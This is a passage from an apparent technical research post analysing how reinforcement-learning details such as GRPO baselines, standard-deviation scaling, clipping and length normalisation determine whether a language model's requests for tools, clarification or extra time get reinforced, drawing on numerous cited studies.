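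Ordinary training already wastes many rollouts this way. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that up to 80% of prompts produced groups of rollouts with identical rewards, which give no learning signal. They saved time by skipping prompts that the model had recently answered correctly in every rollout. Giving every rollout the same reward would remove the learning signal from all prompts.

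A developer could instead give 0.9 for a failure and 1.0 for a success. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so these rewards produce practically the same advantages as 0 and 1, and the model learns the task about as well. In a version without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, the advantages are ten times smaller. The higher rewards might satisfy a request that is only about the recorded number, but they won't satisfy a request for training to reinforce whatever the model did. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so unless they are all zero, some rollouts have negative ones.

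Mallen's proposal for Redwood Research avoids the conflict because the reward of 1 comes at deployment, in an update that developers never apply to the deployed model. That model wasn't going to learn from the task anyway, so no learning signal is lost. Developers could in principle do something similar during training. They would compute the real update from the test results, compute a second update on a copy of the model using a reward of 1, and then delete the copy. The second update would need a baseline below 1, or it would not change the copy.

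All of this works only if the model doesn't care how training changes its weights. Mallen acknowledges that if a model has preferences about its own training, developers may be unable to both satisfy them and train it to be more useful.

### Tool calls and clarifying questions that the environment answers

Models in training routinely call tools and ask users clarifying questions, and the environment usually responds. These requests are analogues of the ones a developer might worry about, but they don't test what a model itself wants. A model that asks to zoom in on a picture may want only a correct answer, or may want nothing at all. The same kind of training update acts on both kinds of request, so studies of tool calls and clarifying questions can still show whether getting what it asked for is enough to make a model ask more.

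Training can make a model call tools more or less often. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that training on number puzzles raised tool calls from below one per rollout to about one, while accuracy improved. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a model trained on maths problems, with reward only for correct answers, went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), calls to image tools fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12.

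The most informative study is by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*. They gave one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a tool for zooming into images and another for running code. They fine-tuned three versions of it, each on a different set of 2,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations that used tools contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They then trained all three versions in the same way, with 32 GRPO updates, five rollouts per question, and a reward only for a correct final answer.

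| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Questions with a tool call, before | After | Effect of tool access on accuracy, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | −0.3 points |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | −14.7 points |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | −20.1 points |

Access to tools did the most harm in the version whose calls later fell the most. Hu and colleagues derive the change in the rate of tool use as I(1 − I)(C − D), where I is the rate, C is accuracy in rollouts with a tool call and D is accuracy in rollouts without one. This is the covariance formula with different letters. (The factor I(1 − I) appears once in their change of rate and not twice, because they idealise the update as acting directly on the probabilities of whole rollouts.)

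The effect of tool access only approximates C − D, because it averages over all questions, including those where the model didn't call a tool. In the first version the effect was slightly negative, yet tool calls became more common. That can happen if the model calls tools on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues warn that accuracy in rollouts with a tool call doesn't show whether the tool helped. To find that out, a developer would have to randomise which calls get an answer. But the raw difference is the right number for predicting the push, because the push depends on which questions the model calls tools on as much as on whether the tools help.

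A longer run of 64 updates is a better test because one version's rate of tool use changed direction. Hu and colleagues trained a new version on only the 320 demonstrations from the third set that had the most reasoning before each call. Its rate of tool use fell from 58% to 3% after 16 updates, then rose to 19% by the end. In the version trained on the full set, the rate fell from 60% to 0.1%. After 32 updates, tool access raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the version trained on more reasoning and lowered it by 2.7 points in the other. Both environments answered calls the same way throughout, so the answers alone can't explain why only one version began calling tools again.

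The one-dial formula predicts speed less accurately. In the version trained on the full set, the rate fell from 60% to 12% in the first eight updates, and from 2.1% to 0.2% between updates 32 and 48. Both drops are about 2.4 on the θ scale, but the second took twice as many updates. With a constant reward difference, the factor p(1 − p) should have made it take more than ten times as many. One likely reason is that updates on one question also change how the model behaves on others, so a request that has become rare may disappear faster than the formula predicts.

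Under the same policy of granting requests, asking a clarifying question can raise the reward on one prompt and lower it on another. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a model to work out which item a shopper means. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. A simulated shopper truthfully answers up to three questions. If two jackets fit the description, guessing averages 0, while asking a question that settles the matter and then answering scores 0.9. If only one jacket fits, answering immediately scores 1, while asking a question first scores 0.9.

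GRPO started from a model that already asked whenever a request was ambiguous and never when it was unambiguous, and the model kept asking in all five runs. This is consistent with the formula but supports it only weakly, because training barely raises or lowers the probability of a choice the model already makes almost every time.

One run also went wrong in a way that couldn't be predicted from the average push. After about 8,000 training episodes, the model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. At least two items still fitted at that point, so its answer had at most a 50% chance of being right, and another useful question would have raised the expected reward by well over the 0.1 deducted for asking it. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. GRPO may have contributed because it assigns a single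 advantage to each rollout, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy note gives no separate credit to each question. Chance may also have contributed, since each group had only four rollouts.

Other studies changed the reward but not the tool. Kim and colleagues started with a model that already knew how to zoom into images and trained it on questions about the positions of objects. When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of rollouts that used the tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose. When they added a bonus for correct answers that had used the tool, the model used it constantly, with little further gain in accuracy. The bonus raises m₁ but not m₀, so the formula predicts the increase in tool use. It explains the fall without the bonus only if rollouts that zoomed scored lower than those that didn't. Kim and colleagues instead suspect that training favours shorter rollouts,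 though the fall persisted when they changed the loss to reduce that bias.

A model can keep a habit after the bonus that created it is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using tools, then trained it without any tool bonus. The model went on making three to five tool calls per sample, while a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one. So a request that has been rewarded may not fade just because the developer stops rewarding it.

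Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL without access to its zoom tool, then restored it for testing. The model called the tool much less often than before training. No training rollout could have contained a call, so the formula's covariance between calling and reward can't have caused the drop. Training on direct answers probably strengthened a general habit of answering directly. Removing access made much less difference in Qwen3-VL, a newer model already trained to use the tool.

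## Checking which baseline the training uses

Training code may subtract a group mean, a batch mean, another network's prediction, or nothing at all. The choice doesn't affect the average update, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the output the model sampled. The proof takes two lines. Write P(o) for the probability of output o and ∂ for the derivative with respect to any one weight. Subtracting a baseline b removes this from the average update:

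E[b · ∂ln P(o)] = b · Σ P(o) · ∂P(o)/P(o) = b · Σ ∂P(o)

= b · ∂[Σ P(o)] = b · ∂(1) = 0

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1, so making some outputs more likely lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. Mishra and colleagues give a token-by-token version of this proof, as do Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO. The baseline for a token may depend on the prompt and on everything written before that token, but not on the token itself.

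Together with the formula p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), this means that if reward is unrelated to asking, the average push on the request is zero with or without a baseline. So a developer can't make granting a request reinforce it on average just by choosing a poor baseline.

The proof covers only updates that multiply an advantage by this derivative. Kimi-style objectives instead fit the policy to a target, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the wrong baseline can change which policy fits best.

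### Chance drift without a baseline

The baseline changes individual updates but not their average. Suppose the bug-fixing model has p = 0.5 and trains with a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 for every rollout and no baseline. If the sampled rollout contains the request, θ rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and p goes from 0.5 to 0.62. If it doesn't, θ falls by 0.5 and p goes to 0.38. Each update makes only one of these changes to θ, even though they average to zero.

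Each update starts where the last one ended. At p = 0.62 the model is more likely to ask again. Another request raises p to 0.71, and one after that raises it to 0.76. Ten requests in a row bring it to 0.91. If p stayed at 0.5, ten in a row would happen in about 0.1% of runs, but because each request makes the next more likely, it happens in 6.6%. Given enough updates, p will at some point rise above 0.99 and at another fall below 0.01, even though both choices always receive the same reward.

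Subtracting the mean reward of 1 stops this, because every advantage is then zero. When rewards vary, the baseline removes only part of the noise. Suppose asking is unrelated to passing and 90% of rollouts pass. Subtracting 0.9 makes the variance of the push ten times smaller. If only 50% pass, subtracting 0.5 halves the variance. So a missing baseline adds the most noise on tasks the model nearly always solves.

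A learning rate of 1 is unrealistically large. At 0.1, the same amount of drift takes about a hundred times as many updates, and averaging each update over many rollouts slows the drift further. But a request that became common by chance looks the same in the final model as one that became common because it earned more reward. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps to tell them apart, since chance should make the request more common in some runs and less common in others.

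### Committal updates

If every reward is still 1 but the baseline is 2, every advantage is −1, so sampling a request at p = 0.5 lowers p to 0.38. The steps are as large as they were with no baseline and still average zero, but each step now makes the next one more likely to go in the opposite direction.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Wesley Chung, Valentin Thomas and colleagues call updates committal if they strengthen whatever the model sampled, and non-committal if they weaken it. They compared the two on bandits, simple choice problems where each option has a payoff. Their main example had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the worst option and 0.6% on the best.

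To rule out variance as the explanation, Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, then shifted it by 0.5 in each direction. The two shifted baselines give updates with equal variance. They ran each version fifteen times:

| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum-variance, minus 0.5 | Runs settled quickly, some on the 0.7 option |
| Minimum-variance | Some runs settled on the 0.7 option |
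| Minimum-variance, plus 0.5 | All runs reached the best option |
| The policy's average reward | All runs headed for the best option, some slowly |

The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it may be lower than 0.7, the middle option's reward. Sampling the middle option then produces a positive advantage, so the policy commits to that option before sampling the best one often enough. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, every update makes the best option more likely, whichever option the policy sampled.

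In a simpler test, two options gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the option with zero reward had an advantage of +1. Across 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share ending on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. The same pattern appeared in a 10 × 10 grid of rooms containing goals with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the policy with the lowest baseline got stuck without reaching any goal.

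These experiments used natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the probability of the sampled choice and therefore takes very large steps after rare choices. GRPO's basic update is plain policy gradient. For plain policy gradient with two options, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy eventually reaches the better one, but in their simulations a negative baseline could still leave it near the worse one for a long time. In a training run of limited length, that may be no better than getting stuck permanently.

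*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why the average reward works well as a baseline. It proves that when all rewards are positive, natural policy gradient without a baseline has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option. With the policy's true average reward as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, the method reaches the best option with probability 1. After t updates, its expected shortfall in reward is at most proportional to 1/t.

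The baseline matters because it limits how fast the policy becomes certain when it keeps sampling the same option. Without a baseline, the total probability of the other options shrinks exponentially, fast enough that the policy may never sample any of them again. With the baseline, a dominant option's reward is almost equal to the average reward, so its advantage is tiny. The total probability of the other options then shrinks no faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of updates, which is slow enough to guarantee that the policy eventually samples one of them. Lower variance can't explain the difference, because the variance of these updates grows without limit in both cases as the policy nears certainty.

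"Eventually" can be a long time. In a simulation with twenty options and very noisy rewards, the policy began with 88% of its probability on an option worth 0.95 and took about 8 million updates to shift to one worth 0.97. The proof also requires the baseline to be the true average reward, and Mei and colleagues left open what happens with an estimate. In language-model training, the baseline is always an estimate, often from as few as eight rollouts.

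### Batch means and group means

Suppose the model asks for time in all eight rollouts of a group and passes in all eight, on a prompt where p is 0.9. The whole batch includes many harder prompts, and its average reward is 0.5.

| Baseline | Value here | Each rollout's advantage | Push on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 | +0.10 |
| Mean of the batch | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Mean of the group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
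| Mean of the other seven rollouts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate value network | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that the model always passes on this prompt.)

With a batch mean, a request made in every rollout can therefore get a push from a single group. Over many groups the pushes still cancel. All eight rollouts ask in 43% of groups, giving +0.05 each time. When one rollout doesn't ask, the push is −0.0125, and when two don't, it is −0.075. The average over all groups is zero, as the two-line proof requires. (Strictly, the batch mean includes the rollout's own reward, but in a batch of a thousand this shrinks the push by only a thousandth.)

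With a batch-mean baseline, rollouts that contain a request can have a positive average advantage in the logs even when training doesn't reinforce the request. Suppose the model asks in 80 of 100 rollouts on easy prompts, which all pass, and in 20 of 100 rollouts on hard prompts, which all fail. The batch mean is 0.5, so 80 of the rollouts with a request have an advantage of +0.5 and 20 have −0.5, an average of +0.3. The net effect on the request is zero because the effects cancel within each set of prompts. On the easy prompts, the 80 rollouts with a request make asking more likely, and the 20 without one make it less likely by the same total amount. On the hard prompts, the 20 failures with a request make asking less likely, and the 80 without one offset this.

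The earlier shortcut of adding up the requesters' advantages and dividing by the group size works only when the advantages in each group sum to zero. When the baseline is a batch mean, they generally don't, so the calculation has to use (r − b)(y − p), with a separate estimate of p for each prompt. It is usually easier to ignore the logged advantages and compare m₁ with m₀ within each prompt.

Using the mean of the other rollouts in the group, a method called RLOO or leave-one-out, satisfies the condition of the proof exactly, since a rollout's own reward never enters its own baseline. But switching from the group mean to leave-one-out hardly changes anything. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for every rollout

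rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others)

In a group of eight rollouts with five passes, a passing rollout scores 0.375 above the group mean and 0.429 above the mean of the other seven. The first advantage is seven-eighths of the second, and this ratio is the same for every rollout. The two baselines therefore push the request's probability in the same direction in every update, and a slightly different learning rate makes the updates identical.

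Developers can also average over more rollouts of the same prompt. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) considers batches that contain several copies of one prompt. GRPO averages the rewards only within each copy's own group, while the alternatives pool the rewards from all the copies or use rewards from nearby training steps. An average of past rewards may be slightly out of date, but it can't depend on the output being judged, so it adds noise but not bias.

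### A learned value function

PPO's second network, the value network or critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. Just before the bug-fixing model decides whether to ask, an accurate critic predicts its average reward, p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. If the model asks, the expected reward becomes m₁, so the advantage of asking is

m₁ − [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The advantage of not asking is −p(m₁ − m₀). Averaging the pushes from the two choices gives p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), the same as before. If p is 0.99 and asking raises the average reward by 0.2, the advantage of asking is only 0.002. A nearly universal request gets almost no push here either, because the critic's predicted reward is already close to the average reward for asking.

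Training with a critic, unlike GRPO, can give different advantages to different parts of the same rollout. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the request and 0.7 after the environment grants the extra time, and the tests then pass, for a reward of 1. If the advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction, the request gets +0.5 and the code written after the grant gets +0.3. The later code gets less credit because the critic's prediction already included the benefit of the extra time.

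Most implementations use a more complicated rule, described in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), with a setting, λ, between 0 and 1. At each token, the code computes the change in the critic's prediction, using the actual reward in place of a prediction after the last token. A token's advantage is the sum of the changes from that token on, each multiplied by one more factor of λ than the one before. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the prediction made before the token. That prediction is an ordinary baseline, so even a badly wrong critic doesn't change the average push.

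When λ is below 1, the critic's later predictions remain in the advantage, and these depend on whether the model asked. Suppose the extra time makes no difference to the reward, but after a grant the critic predicts a reward 0.1 too high and keeps doing so until the tests run. The request gets credit for the rise of 0.1 immediately. The correction comes only at the end, n tokens later, multiplied by λⁿ. The request's advantage is therefore too high by

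0.1 × (1 − λⁿ)

With λ at 0.99 and 500 tokens still to come, λⁿ is 0.007, so almost all of the critic's error remains. The update then reinforces the request as if asking had raised the reward by 0.1. If the critic underestimates the reward of rollouts where the request is granted, training discourages the request instead. If the critic is off by the same amount after asking and after not asking, the errors cancel, so only the difference between them matters.

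This could easily happen when a developer starts granting requests partway through training. The critic learned from rollouts in which the environment refused requests, or in which an earlier model wasted its extra time. Its predictions take a while to adjust.

In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. Their improved version of PPO was stable with λ at 1 but became unstable at 0.99, partly because the critic predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Limiting its output to that range made training stable again.

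The paper recommends making λ depend on the length of the rollout, so that the final reward has about the same weight for the first token whether the rollout is long or short. With its preferred setting, a request would keep about 39% of the critic's error if a fifth of the rollout were still to come, and about 92% if the request came at the very start. The figure in the 500-token example was over 99%.

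A developer can check for this bias by taking rollouts in which the environment granted a request and comparing the critic's predictions just after the grant with the rewards those rollouts eventually got. The developer can then do the same for rollouts without a request. Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, can be misleading. When Qi and colleagues trained the critic partly on its own earlier predictions, explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was predicting its own errors well, but training remained unstable. Training the critic on the actual final rewards fixed this.

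Critics are becoming relevant again because groups take a lot of compute on long agent tasks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with one rollout per prompt, so the pushes on a request can't cancel within a group. A simplified version without a pretrained critic performed worse early in training, and *Li²SAO* (2026) traced the gap to the critic's poor early predictions. It starts with group comparisons instead and switches to single rollouts once the critic is accurate enough. The baseline changes at the switch, so the logs from before and after it need separate calculations.

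### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fix the bug, but one makes a request and the developer deducts 0.01 for it. That rollout scores 0.99 and the other seven score 1.00. The requester is 0.00875 below the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0033 gives it an advantage of −2.65. A rollout that fails while the other seven succeed gets the same advantage. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives −2.47 in both cases.) The push on the request is −0.33 with the division and −0.001 without it.

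The effect is most extreme in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The better rollout therefore always gets +1 and the worse one −1.

Dividing by a positive number can't reverse the push from any one group. But it changes how much each group counts, and that can reverse the average. Suppose a prompt produces two kinds of group equally often, with 0.01 deducted for every request:

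| Group | Requesters' rewards | Others' rewards | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 0.99 (four) | 1 (four) | −0.0025 | −0.50 |
| Some fail | 0.99 (four), −0.01 (one) | 1 (one), 0 (two) | +0.107 | +0.222 |
| Average | | | +0.052 | −0.139 |

In these groups, asking goes with a much higher pass rate when passing is in doubt, and otherwise lowers the reward only slightly. Training reinforces the request without the division but discourages it with the division, because a deduction of 0.01 then counts as much as a failed fix whenever the rollouts' rewards don't otherwise differ. A developer who grants requests but deducts a little reward for each one may unintentionally train the model to stop making them.

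When rewards are only 0 or 1, the division matters much less. Bay and Yearick prove an identity for this case, and applied to a request it says that

push = σ × (share of successes that asked − share of failures that asked)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. In group (a) from earlier, two of the five successes and all three failures asked, so the difference is −0.6 and σ is 0.48. The push is −0.29 with the division and −0.14 without it.

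*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of any two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. A change that small can reverse the average push only if the pushes for and against the request were already fairly close. In groups of 64 the factor can reach about 4, because one failure in 64 gives a much smaller standard deviation than one in eight.

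Li and colleagues ran into the problem with fractional rewards while training a model to recommend films. They considered scoring each recommendation by the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. With the division, matching one user out of 40 could earn the same advantage as matching all 40. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, but a version with controls on the length of the list trained normally, so divergence is a worst case rather than the usual result.

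The main objection to dividing by the standard deviation, raised by Liu and colleagues, is that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, even when rewards are only 0 or 1. When they derive the update from the goal of maximising average reward, the standard deviation does not appear in it. Other reinforcement learning methods also rescale advantages, but usually by one number for the whole batch, which does not change the relative weights of prompts.

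Bay and Yearick credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with showing that, for large groups, training with the division instead maximises the arcsine of the square root of each prompt's pass rate. This value rises steeply when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. Using measured pass rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. If a model asks for more time mainly on very hard tasks, the division gives those requests more influence on training.

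Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a reasonable case for dividing by the standard deviation in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They argue that the division works as an automatic step size. They prove that when a prompt's rewards vary less, its average reward curves less sharply as the weights change. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on such prompts, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the steps larger. The argument assumes that updates on different prompts barely interfere with one another, which they found to be roughly true except late in training. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the division worked better than either no rescaling or rescaling by one number for all prompts. With 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

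Other comparisons are also mixed:

- On a number puzzle called Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% average accuracy without the division and 60% with it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84% and 86%.
- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found no clear difference in the ability to answer questions when rewards were 0 or 1.
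- With finely graded rewards, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training improved faster without the division. Its explanation is that rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 otherwise get about the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1.

*GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The model's outputs had the right format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, although average accuracy was nearly the same. This is probably because the division turns a small difference in formatting into a full-sized advantage when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct. That is useful if the small reward is for something the developer wants the model to learn. But the division would also amplify a small penalty for requests, which would then discourage asking much more than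 its size suggests.

Developers of open models handle the division differently. The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that training leaves the division out, citing the objection by Liu and colleagues, and drops groups in which every reward is the same. Li and colleagues list a 2025 paper from the French company Mistral among those that scale by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That rule would divide both groups in the table above by the same number, and the average push on the request would stay positive.

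## Checking whether the pushes cancel in a real language model

When all eight rollouts in group (c) asked for time, the pushes on the request cancelled exactly. This result depends on the one-dial simplification and on the training code using all eight rollouts in one update. A real model may write "could I have ten more minutes?" early in one rollout and "I need more time" late in another, and the weights that produce those words also produce everything else it writes.

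### How tokens affect one another

Cheng and colleagues, whose covariance rule appeared earlier, worked out what happens token by token. After one small update, the log-probability of token j changes by about

(η/N) · [ A_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ ]

where the sum runs over every other token k in the batch. Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens, A_k is the advantage of the rollout that contains token k, and g_k is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make token k more likely. The overlap ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ is positive when making one token more likely also makes the other more likely. So a token's probability depends on its own rollout's advantage and on the advantages of all the tokens it overlaps with.

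To see which tokens overlap, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the model's final layer, where the overlap is the product of two factors. The first is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two points. The second, for two occurrences of the same token, is (1 − π_j)(1 − π_k), where π is the probability the model gave the token. If the word "minutes" had a probability of 0.2 in one rollout and 0.3 in another, this factor is 0.56. If it had a probability of 0.99 in both, the factor is 0.0001. For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero. Strong overlap therefore occurs mainly between occurrences of the same token that the model was unsure about. Using only the final layer is a rough approximation, since updating that layer alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update.

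The cancellation hypothesis follows from this. Text that appears in both successful and failed rollouts gets opposing pushes, which cancel, while text more typical of successes is reinforced on balance. The feature in the covariance rule can be any direction in the weights, including one that several wordings of a request share. The pushes on that shared feature cancel if every rollout has it equally, but the pushes on features that differ between wordings may not.

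Cheng and colleagues checked whether the pushes cancel in three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using maths problems in batches of 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. They recorded every token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to their own rollout's advantage, and the share of tokens that became more likely was about the same in successful and failed rollouts. This pattern largely disappeared when they left the failed rollouts out of the update. So a developer can't tell from a rollout's advantage whether the update made a request in that rollout more or less likely.

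A second test measured how other tokens in an update affected a chosen token's probability, by comparing a normal update with one that left out a selected set of those tokens. Sets of random tokens raised the chosen token's probability in about 50% of cases, which is no better than chance. Sets of occurrences of the same token that the model had been unsure about raised it in about 75% of cases. Sets that met only one of those two conditions raised it in 66% and 43% of cases.

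They also checked whether the pushes that didn't cancel made useful text more likely. From selected points in the rollouts, they sampled 256 continuations with a given token forced and 256 without forcing it. Tokens that the update had made more likely led to success more often than tokens it had made less likely, whichever kind of rollout they came from. As the hypothesis predicts, this gap shrank or reversed when a batch contained very few successes or very few failures, because there were then few opposing pushes to cancel the others.

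Cheng and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent for the masking test because Adam, the optimiser normally used in training, would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure. This leaves a gap in the evidence about ordinary training. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves nearly every weight by the same distance, and only the gradient's sign matters. A small leftover push that keeps the same sign may therefore have more effect in ordinary training than its size suggests.

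### Requests at different points

The one-dial calculation used the same request rate, p, for every rollout. In a real model, the rate depends on what the model has already written. Suppose all four rollouts in a group ask for time. The two that pass ask at a point where the model asks 90% of the time, and the two that fail ask at a point where it asks 50%. With advantages of +1 and −1, each pass pushes the general tendency to ask by +0.1 and each failure pushes it by −0.5. The average push over the group is −0.2, even though every rollout asks and the advantages sum to zero.

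That leftover push comes from a single update. At the second kind of point, half of all rollouts don't ask, and each of those that fails pushes towards asking by 0.5. If they fail as often as the rollouts that ask, the pushes average to zero over many groups.

The same reasoning changes the conclusion about selection. In the earlier example of a model that asks mostly when it is stuck, rollouts with a request pass less often than the others (45% against 50%). But the model can only tell that it is stuck from the text so far. Among rollouts that have reached the same stuck point, 45% of those with a request pass, compared with 30% of those without one. Training therefore makes the model more likely to ask at that point. The low rewards of stuck rollouts make it less likely to write the earlier text that got it stuck.

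The overall request rate may still fall because fewer rollouts get stuck, even as the model becomes more likely to ask when it does get stuck. Comparing m₁ with m₀ across whole rollouts helps predict how often rollouts will contain a request, but predicting what the model will do in a particular situation requires comparing rollouts that were in that situation.

### Groups split across updates

Cheng and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts at a time and used them for four successive updates of 256 each. Training code often assigns rollouts to such updates at random or by token count, so each update gets about two of a prompt's eight rollouts.

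In group (c), each of the five passes has an advantage of +0.375 and each of the three failures has −0.625. If four passes land in one update and the remaining four rollouts in the next, the advantages sum to +1.5 in the first update, which reinforces the request, and −1.5 in the second, which discourages it. In the one-dial model with p at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the second update undoes all but about 0.3% of the first. Splitting a group therefore has little lasting effect in the toy model as long as the steps are small. Splitting is riskier in a real model, because Adam may rescale the two steps differently and the second update starts from changed weights.

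Keeping each prompt's rollouts in the same update improved training. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks. The last column shows the results with an added rule that each update must contain enough successes and enough failures.

| Model | Rollouts split up | Kept together | Kept together and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
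| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

When Cheng and colleagues did the opposite and put successes and failures into separate updates, performance dropped substantially. The largest gain in the table came from the model whose ordinary training run collapsed, so part of the benefit is stability. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a habit unrelated to reward drifts less when groups stay together. Still, keeping groups together takes little extra work and removes one reason to doubt the calculation.

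### Clipping

When training code makes several updates from the same rollouts, it usually limits how far each token's probability can move. The code divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2 if its rollout has a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. The limits don't affect the first update after sampling, because every ratio is still 1.

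The limits affect common and rare choices differently. If the model asks with a probability of 0.9, the ratio can never exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. This is below the upper limit of 1.2, so successful rollouts with the request can always push its probability higher. The probability of not asking starts at 0.1 and reaches its upper limit at 0.12, so successful rollouts without the request can do little to weaken the habit in one round of updates. Failed rollouts with the request can still lower the probability of asking to as little as 0.72.

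Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training, so its effect on a request in any one update should be small. But clipping, unlike a split group, tends to favour choices that are already common, so its effects could build up over many updates.

### Division by response length

GRPO in its original form divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Suppose four rollouts all ask for time. Two succeed in 100 tokens, with an advantage of +1, and two fail in 400 tokens, with an advantage of −1. Each token of the request gets 1/100 from each success and −1/400 from each failure:

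2 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.0025 = +0.015

Without the division, the sum would be zero. With it, the update favours the request, although every rollout made it.

Over many updates, this leftover accumulates only if the request is related to length or success. If rollouts without the request have the same mixture of short successes and long failures, they also have a positive average after the division, and they push towards not asking. The two effects cancel when weighted by how often each kind of rollout occurs.

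Now suppose asking makes failures longer and changes nothing else. Half the rollouts with the request pass in 100 tokens, and the other half fail in 400. Half the rollouts without it also pass, but all of them take 100 tokens. Advantage divided by length averages (0.01 − 0.0025)/2 = +0.00375 with the request and zero without it. Training therefore reinforces the request on average, about as strongly as if asking had raised the pass rate by 19 percentage points in rollouts of 100 tokens. If asking lengthened successes instead of failures, training would discourage the request just as strongly.

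This division is probably the most important implementation detail to check for requests for more time. Checking it means reading the code as well as the method's published formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five open-source projects (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

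Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Cheng and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens in the group. Either way, all four rollouts in the example get the same weight and the sum is zero again.

### Penalties that spread to good rollouts

A failed rollout can also reduce the probability of text in successful rollouts. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this in three small models on maths questions. For each question they sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They made a single GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and restored the original weights before the next question.

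Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that closely resembled the right ones, such as answers that were correct until the last step or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO also penalizes the steps that such an answer shares with the correct ones.

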